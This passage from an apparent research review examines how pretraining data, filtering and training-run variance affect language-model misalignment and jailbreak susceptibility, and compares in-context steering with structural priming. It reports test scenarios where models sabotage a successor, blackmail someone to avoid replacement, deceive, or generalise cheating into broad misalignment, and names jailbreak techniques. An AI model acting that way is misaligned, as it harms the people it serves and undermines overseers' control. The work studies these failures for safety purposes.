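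They also tried fiction, which seems a more natural source of characters. One set of documents rewrote old novels, such as Huckleberry Finn, to include a loyal AI companion. Another set was about a virtuous being who behaved well in many settings. They added these stories near the end of base training, and both sets reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about specific dilemmas did. Much of a story is plot and scenery, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too weak to apply a companion's loyalty on a raft to a decision about sabotaging its successor. But the simplest explanation is that the dilemma documents worked better because they were closer to the test.

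### What remains after post-training

After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining misbehaved less often than the ordinary model (21% against 34%). If the documents had only raised the prior odds of misbehaviour and post-training had shifted every model equally, it should have misbehaved more often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can then target. Each condition had only one model, so the result could also be due to chance variation between training runs.

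The benefit disappeared when the documents came late. Adding documents about misaligned AI only in the last tenth of base training, or only in a short extra stage after it, raised the base model's misaligned choices to 67% and 74% respectively, although it saw far fewer of these documents. After post-training, these models still made misaligned choices 42% and 43% of the time, more than the ordinary model. Late exposure may leave the behaviour fresh without giving the model time to organise it, but nobody has tested this explanation directly. Documents about good AI helped at either stage. Adding them only in a short extra stage worked as well as adding them throughout, with 9% misaligned choices after post-training in both cases.

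A test on a stronger model was less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, about either good AIs or bad ones. The researchers then trained it on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not on safety. On the original two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic chats, both models did at least as well as one trained on neither set of documents, and neither was consistently better than the other. On agentic tasks, all three averaged about the same.

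OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misbehaving may make such failures more salient to the model and so help it learn good conduct faster in later training. Tice and colleagues explain their odd result similarly. If so, a developer cannot tell whether a document is harmful from how the AI in it behaves.

A small number of later training examples can also override what the documents taught. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world of shipping dispatchers who either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. They trained a base model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second version, 164 of the fine-tuning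 decisions favoured profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked about the charter, both versions still described and endorsed it about equally.

So the documents shaped how the model interpreted ambiguous examples, but a few clear examples outweighed the documents. A long prompt can also hold 164 examples, although they may influence the model less than examples in fine-tuning do.

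### Removing text and adding it

The table suggests that adding documents about good AI is much more effective than removing text about AI. Doing both helped a little more. The base model then made misaligned choices 4% of the time, compared with 9% for adding alone. After post-training, the gap was smaller, at 7% for both and 9% for adding alone.

Filtering can work very well for knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens on an unwanted subject made a 1.8-billion-parameter model learn that subject as if it had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power, and that the method became more effective as models grew. A model can't easily work out specialised facts missing from its training data, but it can learn how a manipulative person talks from almost any kind of writing. The pages that activated Vetter and colleagues'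 features included political blogs, fan pages and sarcastic reviews. A filter for text about AI would leave most of these in place, and filtering out all such pages would remove a large part of literature and public argument.

Bad text may even be useful if it is paired with a better response. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about a tenth of a pretraining corpus, including every document that a classifier rated as harmful. Each first-person comment applied a written set of principles to the preceding text. The comments followed a marker that later introduced the assistant's replies. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and gave every model the same post-training. Models trained with comments from the start followed the principles better than a model pretrained on ordinary text or one that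 never learned from the harmful documents. They also chose the riskier action less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted.

In smaller models, third-person comments and plain summaries left a model's grasp of the principles close to that of the ordinary model. This suggests that a model learns more from text written as the assistant than from text describing one, although Tice and colleagues' third-person descriptions worked well on questions that closely matched them. The model's grasp was also close to the ordinary model's when it learned from the comments but not from the harmful documents around them, which supports the idea that the model benefits from learning about bad behaviour and a good character's reaction together.

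A developer could instead remove the post-training examples that seem to teach a bad trait. This may fail if the model already has an assistant character with that trait, because any training that puts it in that role might bring the trait out, even if none of the examples show it. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a given principle. The model with comments throughout pretraining still cited it 21% as often as before, while the model pretrained on ordinary text never did. Refusal seems to depend more directly on post-training examples, because successful jailbreaks fell sharply once the data included some safety examples.

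This objection does not apply to filtering before pretraining, when the character has not yet formed. The difficulty there is that a model can often learn the same thing from the remaining text, a problem that also arose in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* and the induction-head experiments.

### Starting point or susceptibility

Most of these results describe how a model behaves without steering. Tice and colleagues' questions contain no examples of bad behaviour, so they measure only b, the logarithm of the prior odds in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. Vetter and colleagues' figure of 62% doesn't measure susceptibility to prompts either, because it came from activation steering, which shifts b.

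However, Tice and colleagues' figures allow a small test of mild steering, because they asked the same questions with different prompts. One prompt told the post-trained model only that it was an AI assistant, and another added that it was helpful, honest and harmless. The extra words lowered misaligned choices from 41% to 34% in the ordinary model, and from 12% to 9% in the model that had seen good AIs. The odds of a misaligned choice fell by a factor of about 1.4 in both models, although the drop in percentage points was more than twice as large in the ordinary model. The odds also fell by a factor of about 1.4 in the model that had seen misaligned AIs throughout pretraining, and the held-out questions give almost the same factor for all three models.

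This is expected if the documents changed b but not the effect of the prompt. The evidence is suggestive at best. The factor was only about 1.2 in the filtered model, and between 1.2 and 1.6 in the models that saw the documents late, with wide margins of error. The steering also consisted of a few words in favour of good conduct, so we may learn little from it about the effect of 64 examples of bad conduct.

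If the documents change only b, they would still make a model harder to steer into bad behaviour. After post-training, the odds of a misaligned choice in the model trained on documents about good AIs were about a fifth of those in the ordinary model. In the hypothetical case where 36 examples brought a behaviour to even odds, cutting the prior odds to a fifth raises the number needed to about 58.

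The model trained on text about misaligned AIs might behave differently again. After post-training, it starts out misbehaving less than the ordinary model, but its training data included millions of detailed accounts of how a misaligned AI acts. Each bad example in a prompt might then be stronger evidence for a character the model has learned in detail, so that its misbehaviour starts lower and rises faster as examples are added. Tice and colleagues have published all four models, so measuring the many-shot curve of each would settle this.

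### Tests under pressure

Minder and colleagues' jailbreak tests are closer to in-context steering. They used eight sets of attacks, including persuasive rewording, role-play and prompts optimised by a program. The attacks succeeded less often on all the models that had seen comments than on the ordinary and filtered models. Adding comments only at the end of pretraining protected against jailbreaks at least as well as including them from the start. However, the late comments barely improved the model's understanding of the principles and did not reduce its risky choices in the dilemmas.

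A model's values and its resistance to jailbreaks can therefore come from different stages of training, so estimating one from the other is risky. However, three of the eight sets present harmful requests directly, so part of the lower average may reflect a better starting point. The resistance was also easily weakened. After further training on chemistry lessons, direct harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%, whichever corpus the model had started from. Mixing in 5% of safety examples prevented this increase.

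Two of OpenAI's chat tests also put pressure on the model through its context. In one, the model wrote the next reply in real conversations that had reliably led other samples to be deceptive. The models trained on documents about good AIs and on documents about bad AIs scored about the same. In the other, the model faced replacement and had an opportunity to blackmail someone, and the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better. Neither test varied the amount of pressure, so it is unclear from them whether the documents changed how the model behaves without pressure or how strongly it responds to pressure.

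Fine-tuning on narrow harmful advice is a stronger form of pressure, and the documents did not reliably protect against it. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and no version of the corpus was consistently better than the others. This may be because a dataset of bad answers provides so much evidence that a fivefold difference in prior odds hardly matters.

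*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar limit for models that learn to cheat at their training tasks, which can also make them broadly misaligned. Training on synthetic documents convinced a model that such cheating was compatible with good character, and the belief held up under adversarial questioning and debate. But this belief did not stop the misalignment from spreading, whereas presenting the cheating as acceptable in the prompt during training did.

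Of the experiments here, only the one by Baines and colleagues varied the pressure by degrees, by changing how much it cost to follow the charter. Each prompt listed several ships' crews with their prices, and the crew that satisfied the charter cost more than the cheapest one. As the extra cost rose, the model with charter documents and ambiguous fine-tuning kept choosing that crew at about the same rate. When the fine-tuning instead included 164 decisions in favour of profit, the model chose that crew less often as the cost increased. Price is an incentive rather than an example of bad behaviour, and the charter documents came after ordinary pretraining. The experiment still shows that documents can make a model less sensitive to pressure in its prompt, as long as later training doesn't contradict them.

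## How much depends on the corpus and how much on the individual training run

Chang and colleagues measured how much jailbreak success varies between corpora and between training runs on the same corpus. Their study is the most direct test so far of the third premise, that changing the corpus changes the finished model's susceptibility. The corpus considerably affected how often jailbreaks succeeded, but which prompts succeeded depended much more on the individual run.

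### Twin models

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes. Each recipe has three models with 1 billion parameters, each with its own random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave all 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The resulting 150 models each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each.

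A model's vulnerability profile lists how often each prompt succeeded against it, meaning the model failed to refuse. The correlation between two profiles measures whether the same prompts tend to succeed against both models, regardless of how often prompts succeed overall. Suppose four prompts succeed against one model 10%, 20%, 60% and 90% of the time. If each succeeds half as often against a second model, the two profiles correlate perfectly, even though the average falls from 45% to 22.5%. If the rates against a third model are 90%, 60%, 20% and 10%, the average is 45% again, but the correlation with the first model's profile is −0.95.

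Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so Chang and colleagues corrected the correlations for this noise. They call two models from the same pretraining run MZ (monozygotic, or identical) twins. In the table, a reliable prompt is one that succeeds at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Chance that a prompt reliable on one is reliable on the other |
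|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the training run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

The correlation of 0.779 between unrelated models is high partly because some requests and some attacks are stronger than others against any model. The researchers took 1,212 of the prompts, each combining one of 300 requests with one of 91 attack templates, and subtracted the average effect of each request and each template, which left the effect of the particular combination. The correlation was then 0.946 for twins, 0.421 for separate runs of the same recipe and 0.365 for models from different recipes.

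The recipe leaves a trace in the profile. Chang and colleagues tried to identify each model's recipe by comparing its profile with those of other runs, and they were right for 24 of 50 models, compared with two expected from guessing. Identifying the run itself was much easier, and they matched all 75 models to their twins.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

A new seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. To test whether either explained the differences between runs, Chang and colleagues repeated one of the original pretraining runs twice with the same seed. The profiles of models from these three runs correlated at 0.844. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 between twins, so reusing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap.

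The remaining difference comes from the hardware. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding gives slightly different results. In a short test, the weights of runs with the same seed differed by a few parts in a million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of a full run, they were about 94% as far apart as the weights of runs with different seeds.

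Of two more runs, one shared only the starting weights with an original run and the other shared only the data order. Pairs with the same starting weights and pairs with the same data order both correlated at 0.822, and pairs with neither in common correlated at 0.823. So neither seems to determine which jailbreaks work. But this comparison used only four base models, and the standard errors that allow for differences between base models are about 0.05 for starting weights and 0.04 for data order. It could have missed a moderate effect of either. The full reruns are better evidence, because they kept both the same and still produced rather different models.

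Much of the difference between runs may lie in how strongly each model represents a particular prompt as something to refuse. A model's refusal direction is the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Chang and colleagues edited models so that their activations along this direction varied across prompts as another run's did. The edit raised the similarity of their profiles about halfway from the level of separate runs to the level of twins.

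### How often models give way

The average success rate of jailbreaks had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between runs of the same recipe and 2.1 between two post-trainings of the same base model. After a correction for errors in judging the answers, the recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, the run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

This supports the third premise, since every model had the same post-training data. But the interval for the recipe's share of the variance runs from 12% to 70%, and whether the recipe or the run accounts for more depends on the judge. WildGuard, the language model that judged the answers, often labelled refusals as compliance. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the run accounted for 49% of the variance and the recipe for 23%. Where the two judges disagreed, human labels matched Qwen3Guard's about 60% of the time.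 The correlations between profiles were similar with either judge.

The recipe's share doesn't identify which feature of the data matters, but some of the recipes are close to data ablations. They include Dolma 1.7, a mixed corpus, and four variants of it with one or two kinds of text removed. The table gives success rates as judged by WildGuard, which are probably about twice the true rates.

| Corpus | Jailbreak success rate | Change from full Dolma |
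|---|---|---|
| Full Dolma | 54.5% | |
| Without Reddit | 53.8% | −0.7 points |
| Without code | 53.6% | −0.9 points |
| Without mathematics and code | 51.9% | −2.6 points |
| Without Flan (tasks written as instructions) | 50.8% | −3.7 points |

With six models per recipe, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so none of these changes is clearly more than noise. Removing Reddit, an obvious source of arguments and role-play, made almost no difference. This is mild evidence against Reddit being an important source of susceptibility, though the rest of the corpus may contain plenty of similar text.

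Heavy filtering had a much larger effect. The success rate was 48.7% for DCLM, a corpus of web pages, and 52.3% when DataDecide kept only the top 10% of its documents, as ranked by a classifier for educational text. Keeping only the top 3% raised it to 66.4%, the highest of all the recipes. That recipe's pattern of successes across prompts was also unusual. Its models correlated at 0.794 with each other but only 0.647 with models from other recipes, so a drastic change to the corpus can affect which prompts succeed nearly as much as a new run does.

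These results don't show whether the recipe affects susceptibility to jailbreaks or only how often a model refuses without one. On plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, the recipe accounted for 62% of the variance, measured with WildGuard, so some recipes may simply produce models that refuse less often. To measure susceptibility as a change from that baseline, researchers would have to compare each model's answers to the same requests with and without the jailbreak.

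The 19% for post-training covers only the effect of the order of the examples. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public datasets, the success rate on DCLM fell from 49% to 25%, a larger change than the gap between any two of the 25 recipes. When models from the same pretraining run were trained on the two sets of safety data, their profiles correlated at only 0.558. Most of this drop in correlation came from prompts in a collection that had also supplied some of the replaced examples. On the other prompts, the correlation was 0.821. Still, a developer choosing between ordinary web corpora would probably gain more by improving the post-training data.

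### When safety data enters pretraining

A random shuffle spreads every kind of text throughout training, so the reruns can't show what happens when a developer deliberately puts certain documents early or late. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using 1.7-billion-parameter models and 600 billion tokens of text. Their safety data combined harmful web pages, rewritten to explain the danger, with conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. They also trained some models on harmful passages marked with a special tag. They introduced the safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% or after 60%, and trained the models only on safe text until then. A fourth group was trained only on safe text throughout.

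Sam and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, then attacked them with strings of text that a program had optimised against each model. With ordinary sampling, the timing of the safety data made no noticeable difference to how often these attacks succeeded. It mattered only with SafeBeam, a method that generates several continuations at once and repeatedly discards those for which the model assigns the highest probability to the harmful-text tag. With SafeBeam, the attacks succeeded significantly less often against models first trained on the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining than against those trained on it from the start or not at all.

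The result under ordinary sampling is more relevant to susceptibility than the result with SafeBeam, because it measures how the model itself responds to an attack. SafeBeam adds a filter that relies on the model's ability to recognise harmful text, and timing may have affected how useful that ability was. SafeBeam helped less in models trained only on safe text, which is unsurprising because they had never learned the tag.

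Timing had more effect on direct harmful requests. Under ordinary sampling, base models that began seeing safety data partway through training were the safest, and those that had read only safe text were the least safe. This fits the high success rate after heavy educational filtering, and both results suggest that a model may need to read about harmful behaviour to learn to refuse it.

Models that started seeing safety data earlier also saw more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from amount. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. But differences between training runs could also produce an uneven pattern. They appear to have pretrained only one model per condition, and the error bars on their safety results cover only five samples of each model's answers.

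### What one model per corpus can show

In Chang and colleagues' data, of every 100 prompts that worked reliably on one model, about 39 did not work reliably on another run of the same recipe. Changing the recipe as well raised the number only to about 41. Suppose a researcher removes role-play threads from a corpus, pretrains one new model and finds that many jailbreak prompts no longer work. The researcher could probably find something about role-play that those prompts had in common, but most of them would have stopped working reliably in any new run.

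A data ablation with one seed can't show which prompts a corpus feature makes effective. Using the same seed for both corpora would barely help, because repeated runs with the same seed produced models that differed almost as much as models trained with different seeds.

Average success rates are easier to compare, but using one model per corpus is still unreliable. Comparing one model from each of two recipes reversed the order of their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. A single model's success rate had a standard error of 3.4 points as an estimate of its recipe's average. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduced this to 2.0 points, and reaching 1 point would take about twelve runs. Repeating only the post-training helps less, since averaging over four post-training runs of one base model still leaves an error of 2.9 points.

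Several of the experiments on pretraining data used only one seed. Tice and colleagues trained one model per corpus for their study of alignment pretraining, and their error bars cover only variations in the prompt. They cite evidence that training dynamics are surprisingly stable across seeds, but that may be true of general ability and not of safety. Between runs of a DataDecide recipe, the standard deviation was about 0.6 points for the average score on ten benchmarks and 2.7 points for the jailbreak success rate.

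The main HAPAX results of Şahin and colleagues also come from one seed, as do the grammar models of Sindlinger and colleagues and the timing experiments of Lee and colleagues. Wang and Murfet used four seeds per condition, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used five.

Large effects can still be distinguished from variation between training runs. If Tice and colleagues' questions were about as noisy as the jailbreak tests, the difference between two single models would have a standard error of about 5 points. The fall from 45% to 9% misaligned choices after adding documents about good AIs is far too large to be noise, but the rise to 51% after adding documents about misaligned AIs could be. This comparison is rough because the tests and models differ. The loss of copying in the HAPAX model is also much too large to be explained by chance variation between runs.

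Tice and colleagues' late-stage experiments are less exposed to this noise because the models that saw the extra documents only in the last tenth of base training, or after it, came from the same pretraining run as the ordinary model. However, this design can only test text introduced late in training.

Using smaller models allows more runs with the same compute. Each of Chang and colleagues' pretraining reruns took about 745 hours on an H200 chip, so twelve runs on each of two corpora would take about 18,000 hours, roughly what Tice and colleagues used for a single run of their larger model. For a feature whose effect appears at 1 billion parameters, training 24 small models would be a better use of that compute than training one large model.

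### Small models, similar corpora and short prompts

Many behaviours of interest may not appear in such small models. Chang and colleagues found that twins were also much more alike than separate runs at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

The 25 recipes are also fairly similar, since most are filtered or mixed versions of a few large web corpora. Similar corpora should produce similar models, so the study may underestimate how much data can affect which prompts succeed. The results for the recipe with the strictest educational filter suggest that the study does underestimate this effect.

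The prompts are a more serious limitation for many-shot jailbreaking. Each one wraps a single request in a jailbreak, and the researchers did not vary the number of examples. The success rates therefore can't be used to separate the prior odds of compliance (b) from the strength of each example as evidence (γ), and a recipe might have a large effect on only one of them.

The 150 models Chang and colleagues released could help answer this. Their 2,048-token context window is too short for many full answers, but it could hold dozens of short yes-or-no questions like those Bigelow and colleagues used for personas. Researchers could fit b and γ for each model and estimate how much of the variance in each parameter comes from the recipe, the run and the post-training seed. If the structure of the corpus sets γ, it should differ more between recipes with different amounts of repetition and parallel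 phrasing than between runs of the same recipe. If γ varied mainly between runs, changing the recipe would be an unreliable way to make a model less susceptible to many-shot jailbreaking.

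## Priming in people and in language models

People who have just heard a passive sentence are more likely to produce one, even about something unrelated. Psychologists call this reuse of recent sentence patterns structural priming, and they have spent four decades measuring how strong it is, how long it lasts and which sentences cause the most of it. Language models show it too. The research matters for steering because it offers a theory of why some examples have more effect than others, and suggests that examples of rare things have more effect than examples of common ones. If this also holds for steering, a behaviour's share of the corpus would affect both the strength of each example as evidence (γ) and the prior odds of the behaviour (b).

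### Structural priming in people

Kathryn Bock demonstrated the effect in *Syntactic persistence in language production* (1986). She told participants that they were taking a memory test, in which they repeated sentences aloud and described pictures. Some repeated an active sentence about a fan punching a referee, and others repeated its passive version. They then described a picture of lightning striking a church. Those who had repeated the passive were more likely to say that the church was being struck by lightning. The repeated sentence is the prime, and the description is the target. The two shared no people, objects or events, so the participants seemed to be reusing the structure itself.

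Most experiments on language models use another pair of structures. "The chef gave the waiter a spoon" is a double-object sentence, and "The chef gave a spoon to the waiter" is a prepositional one. The two sentences mean the same thing, and hearing either structure makes a speaker more likely to use it next time.

Structural priming is different from semantic and social priming. Semantic priming concerns meaning, as when people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "nurse". Social priming concerns behaviour, as in the claim that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly. Several famous social priming results failed to replicate, but structural priming has replicated much more reliably.

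In 2016, Mahowald, James and colleagues pooled 73 papers in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*. On average, a prime multiplied the odds of its structure by 1.67, which would raise a structure from 50% of sentences to 63%. When the prime and target shared words, the odds were multiplied by 3.26, which would raise the structure from 50% to 77%. Experiments that tested only whether priming occurred had an estimated 82% chance of detecting a real effect. For experiments on what strengthens or weakens priming, the chance was 53%, so the findings in the next three paragraphs are less secure than the basic effect.

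The extra effect of shared words, called the lexical boost, depends on which word the sentences share. After "The lawyer handed the celebrity the present", repeating the verb "handed" strengthens priming, but repeating "the lawyer" does not. The verb's position immediately before the primed structure is unlikely to explain this difference, because *The lexical boost in structural priming* reports the same pattern in sentences that reverse the usual order of subject and verb.

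The boost from shared words fades quickly, while priming without them can last. Hartsuiker and colleagues (2008) found both patterns in written and spoken dialogue. Bock and Griffin (2000) still detected priming after ten unrelated sentences, and Kaschak and colleagues (2011) found effects of repeated exposure a week later. However, some experiments with written sentences found that priming decayed rapidly.

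The inverse frequency effect is the finding that rare structures prime more strongly than common ones. It also applies to combinations of verb and structure. English speakers mostly use "give" with a double object, so a prepositional sentence with "give" is slightly surprising and primes more strongly. Jaeger and Snider (2013) found that priming increased with how unexpected the prime was, given both a speaker's long-term experience of the language and the sentences they had recently heard.

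### Activation and learning

Pickering and Branigan (1998) attribute priming to short-lived activation. In their model, memory links each verb to the structures it can take. A double-object sentence with "gave" leaves both the structure and its link to "gave" active for a while. This makes the structure more likely to recur in the next sentence, especially if the verb is the same. The model explains the lexical boost and why it fades, but not why some effects last a week or why a rare prime should leave more activation than a common one.

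Chang, Dell and Bock (2006) explain priming as a form of learning. They built a neural network that predicts each word of a sentence and adjusts its weights in proportion to its error. An unexpected structure produces a larger error and so a larger adjustment, which accounts for the inverse frequency effect. Because the weights stay changed, priming can last. The theory also fits the finding by Ferreira and colleagues (2008) that people with amnesia show structural priming even when they remember the prime sentences poorly. It has trouble explaining the lexical boost, since a small, lasting change to general knowledge of grammar should not depend so heavily on one repeated verb or disappear within a few sentences. Chang, Dell and Bock attribute the boost to explicit memory of the prime.

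Many researchers accept both mechanisms, and a language model has a counterpart to each. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in proportion to prediction error, much as the learning theory describes. A prompt changes no weights and only produces activations that affect how later tokens are processed. In-context steering should therefore resemble short-lived activation, with a strong effect of shared words and no inverse frequency effect. Experiments have confirmed the effect of shared words but have not clearly shown that the inverse frequency effect is absent.

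### Measuring priming in models

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, built a corpus of about 1.3 million pairs of prime and target sentences from templates. In the main set, the prime and target had no nouns or verbs in common and no closely related ones. The double-object and prepositional pairs shared no words at all. For each target with structure X, they measured

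priming effect = log P(target | prime with structure X) − log P(target | same content in the other structure)

A positive score means the matching prime made the target more likely. In GPT-2 large, this happened for 81.0% of passive targets, 72.1% of double-object targets, 65.4% of prepositional targets and 60.5% of active targets. Chance would give 50%.

The details partly resemble human priming. The effect grew as the number of matching primes increased from one to five, and it weakened when other sentences came between the prime and the target. Sharing a verb strengthened it, but so did sharing only small words such as "the" and "to", which makes little difference in people. For active and double-object sentences, sharing these words strengthened the effect more than sharing a verb did. Nonsensical primes, such as one about an iron throwing a hero to some chocolate, prime people almost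 as strongly as ordinary sentences do. In GPT-2 large, they weakened the effect for passive and double-object targets and eliminated it for the other two types.

Sinclair and colleagues compared several matching primes with a single non-matching one, so part of the increase in the priming effect with more primes may come from the longer context of similar sentences, whatever their structure.

Sinclair and colleagues also tested two LSTMs, an older type of network, trained on text with its sentences in random order. Neither showed notable priming. In such text, the structure of one sentence doesn't help predict the structure of the next, so carrying structure over wouldn't improve a model's predictions. Priming may therefore depend on the order of sentences in the pretraining data. But the LSTMs differed from the other models in architecture as well as data, and nobody has reported the obvious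 control, a transformer trained on the same text with and without shuffling.

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) repeated the test on GPT-2 large and on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, using 15,000 pairs for each condition. Only 26% to 38% of items showed positive priming for both the double-object and the prepositional version. Double-object sentences usually showed positive priming but prepositional ones often did not, whereas people tend to show stronger priming for the prepositional form.

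The lopsidedness partly results from the measure. Human experiments record which of two structures a speaker chooses. The matching quantity for a model is the change in the log odds of one structure against the other, which equals the sum of the two priming effects. If the double-object effect is 1.5 and the prepositional effect is −0.5, the sum is 1.0, so the prime still multiplies the odds of its own structure by 2.7, even though only one effect is positive. The two versions of the sentence also begin with the same words ("The baker gave the"), so any change a prime makes to the log probability of those words adds to one effect and subtracts equally from the other. Jumelet and colleagues found that the two effects were less opposed when they counted only the words after the versions diverge.

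A regression on properties of the sentences explained about a quarter of the variation in the size of the effect (25.7% for prepositional targets and 22.7% for double-object ones). Words shared by the prime and target were the strongest predictors, including prepositions and words like "the". More surprising primes had larger effects, as did primes that used a verb in its less usual structure. Both are inverse frequency effects, and they may explain why double objects prime more strongly in models while prepositional forms prime more strongly in people. The models preferred the prepositional form for most verbs in the test, whereas some studies of American English find that speakers prefer double objects by about two to one.

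Those experiments scored fixed sentences. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) let seven base models complete sentences freely. All seven produced more double-object sentences after double-object primes and more prepositional ones after prepositional primes, even when the prime and target were about unrelated things. The effect was generally larger when the target mentioned someone from the prime.

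Which structure primed more depended on how the increase was measured. The rarer double-object form had the larger relative increase, while the prepositional form had the larger absolute increase. In an invented example, a prime raises a rare structure from 2% to 6% and a common one from 20% to 35%. The common structure gains more percentage points, but the rare one gains more in log odds (1.14 against 0.77). Studies of steering have the same problem, because examples can greatly raise the log odds of a rare behaviour that still hardly appears in the output.

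### Whether models learn from their errors

If only error-driven learning can produce the inverse frequency effect, then finding the effect when a model is primed in its prompt would show that the model somehow computes an error while reading. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) made this argument in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* and tested for the effect with 22 verbs and 92,400 sentence pairs. For each verb, they measured how strongly each model preferred the prepositional form, then how likely the model was to choose that form in a target sentence after a prime containing the verb.

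If surprising primes have more effect, this likelihood should fall as the prime verb's preference for the prepositional form rises. As that preference rises, a prepositional prime becomes less surprising and raises the likelihood less, while a double-object prime becomes more surprising and lowers it more. The inverse frequency effect therefore appears as a negative slope in both columns of the table, which covers sentences with pronouns, such as "bought him a coffee".

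| Model | Slope after prepositional primes | Slope after double-object primes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 | −0.037 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 | −0.086 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059 | −0.099 |
| GPT-3 | −0.078 | −0.078 |

A slope of −0.078 means that the likelihood is 7.8 percentage points lower for a verb that always takes the prepositional form than for one that never does. Both slopes were reliably negative in Llama 2 13B and GPT-3, but only the second was in Llama 2 7B, and neither was in GPT-2 large. Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven in this case, and more so in larger models. The larger models also had different training data, so size may not be the cause.

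The results were less clear for sentences without pronouns. Zhou and colleagues found that sentences of this kind more often use pronouns in a sample of web text, and they suggest that models behave more like error-driven learners on forms they have seen more often. If so, the effect depends on the training corpus. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and nobody has tested it by changing how often such sentences appear in training.

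Imitation could also produce the effect. People wrote the training text, and people are primed more strongly by unusual sentences. Their writing should therefore contain slightly more repetition after a rare structure than after a common one, and a model could learn this pattern without computing any error. Jumelet and colleagues propose training models on data with controlled statistics, which could test this.

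A later experiment by the same Yale group weakens the case for an error signal. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, extracted activation vectors from Llama models that had read several sentences with one verb and one structure. They added each vector to the model's activations as it processed a new sentence with no prime. In Llama 2 13B, vectors from the middle layers onward produced ordinary priming for all 22 verbs. But vectors from verbs that prefer the prepositional form pushed the model further towards that form, which is the reverse of an inverse frequency effect. Editing the vectors to give each verb the opposite preference reversed the pattern, so the model was using the information about verb preference. The vectors also contained information about prediction error, but this did not influence which structure the model then preferred. Nobody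 has yet found an error signal, though one may still act somewhere that a single added vector does not capture.

### Two effects of one sentence

Activation and learning both predict that an ordinary prime leads to more of the same structure, but their predictions differ for a sentence that readers first misunderstand. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader takes the deer to be what the man hunted, then reaches "ran" and has to start again. Activation should leave traces of the abandoned reading, while learning from the error should favour the correct one.

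Van Gompel and colleagues (2006) found that an initial misreading of a sentence can still influence people after they abandon it. After reading a sentence that invited such a misreading, participants completed a fragment like "While the nurse washed" with an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% when a comma had prevented the misreading.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found both effects in open models. In 22 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the misleading sentence raised the log odds of reading the next sentence in the same mistaken way by 0.72 on average. This was about three-quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really was the object. The models also adapted towards the correct reading, and nearly all of them adapted more when the word that revealed the mistake was more surprising. This showed mainly in how well they predicted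 a later sentence of the same type, and less in the structure they preferred to write.

The two effects came from different places in the prompt. Ding replaced the model's activations at "the deer" with activations from a version of the sentence that had a comma. This removed most of the mistaken reading's influence, and nearly all of it in the two largest models tested. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" left that influence intact. A prompt can therefore have one effect that scales with error and another that resembles leftover activation, so a single curve for the strength of examples may combine the two.

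### Counting gives the same result

Simple counting also produces the inverse frequency effect, so the effect does not show that a learner computes errors. Suppose a learner has seen a common structure 90 times and a rare one 10 times, and uses the ratio of those counts as the odds. Another rare case changes the odds of the rare structure from 10/90 to 11/90, which raises its log odds by log(11/10), or 0.095. Another common case raises the log odds of the common structure by log(91/90), or 0.011. The rare case has almost nine times the effect, although each case only adds one to a count. A Bayesian updates an unknown proportion in the same way when the prior is worth 90 cases of one kind and 10 of the other.

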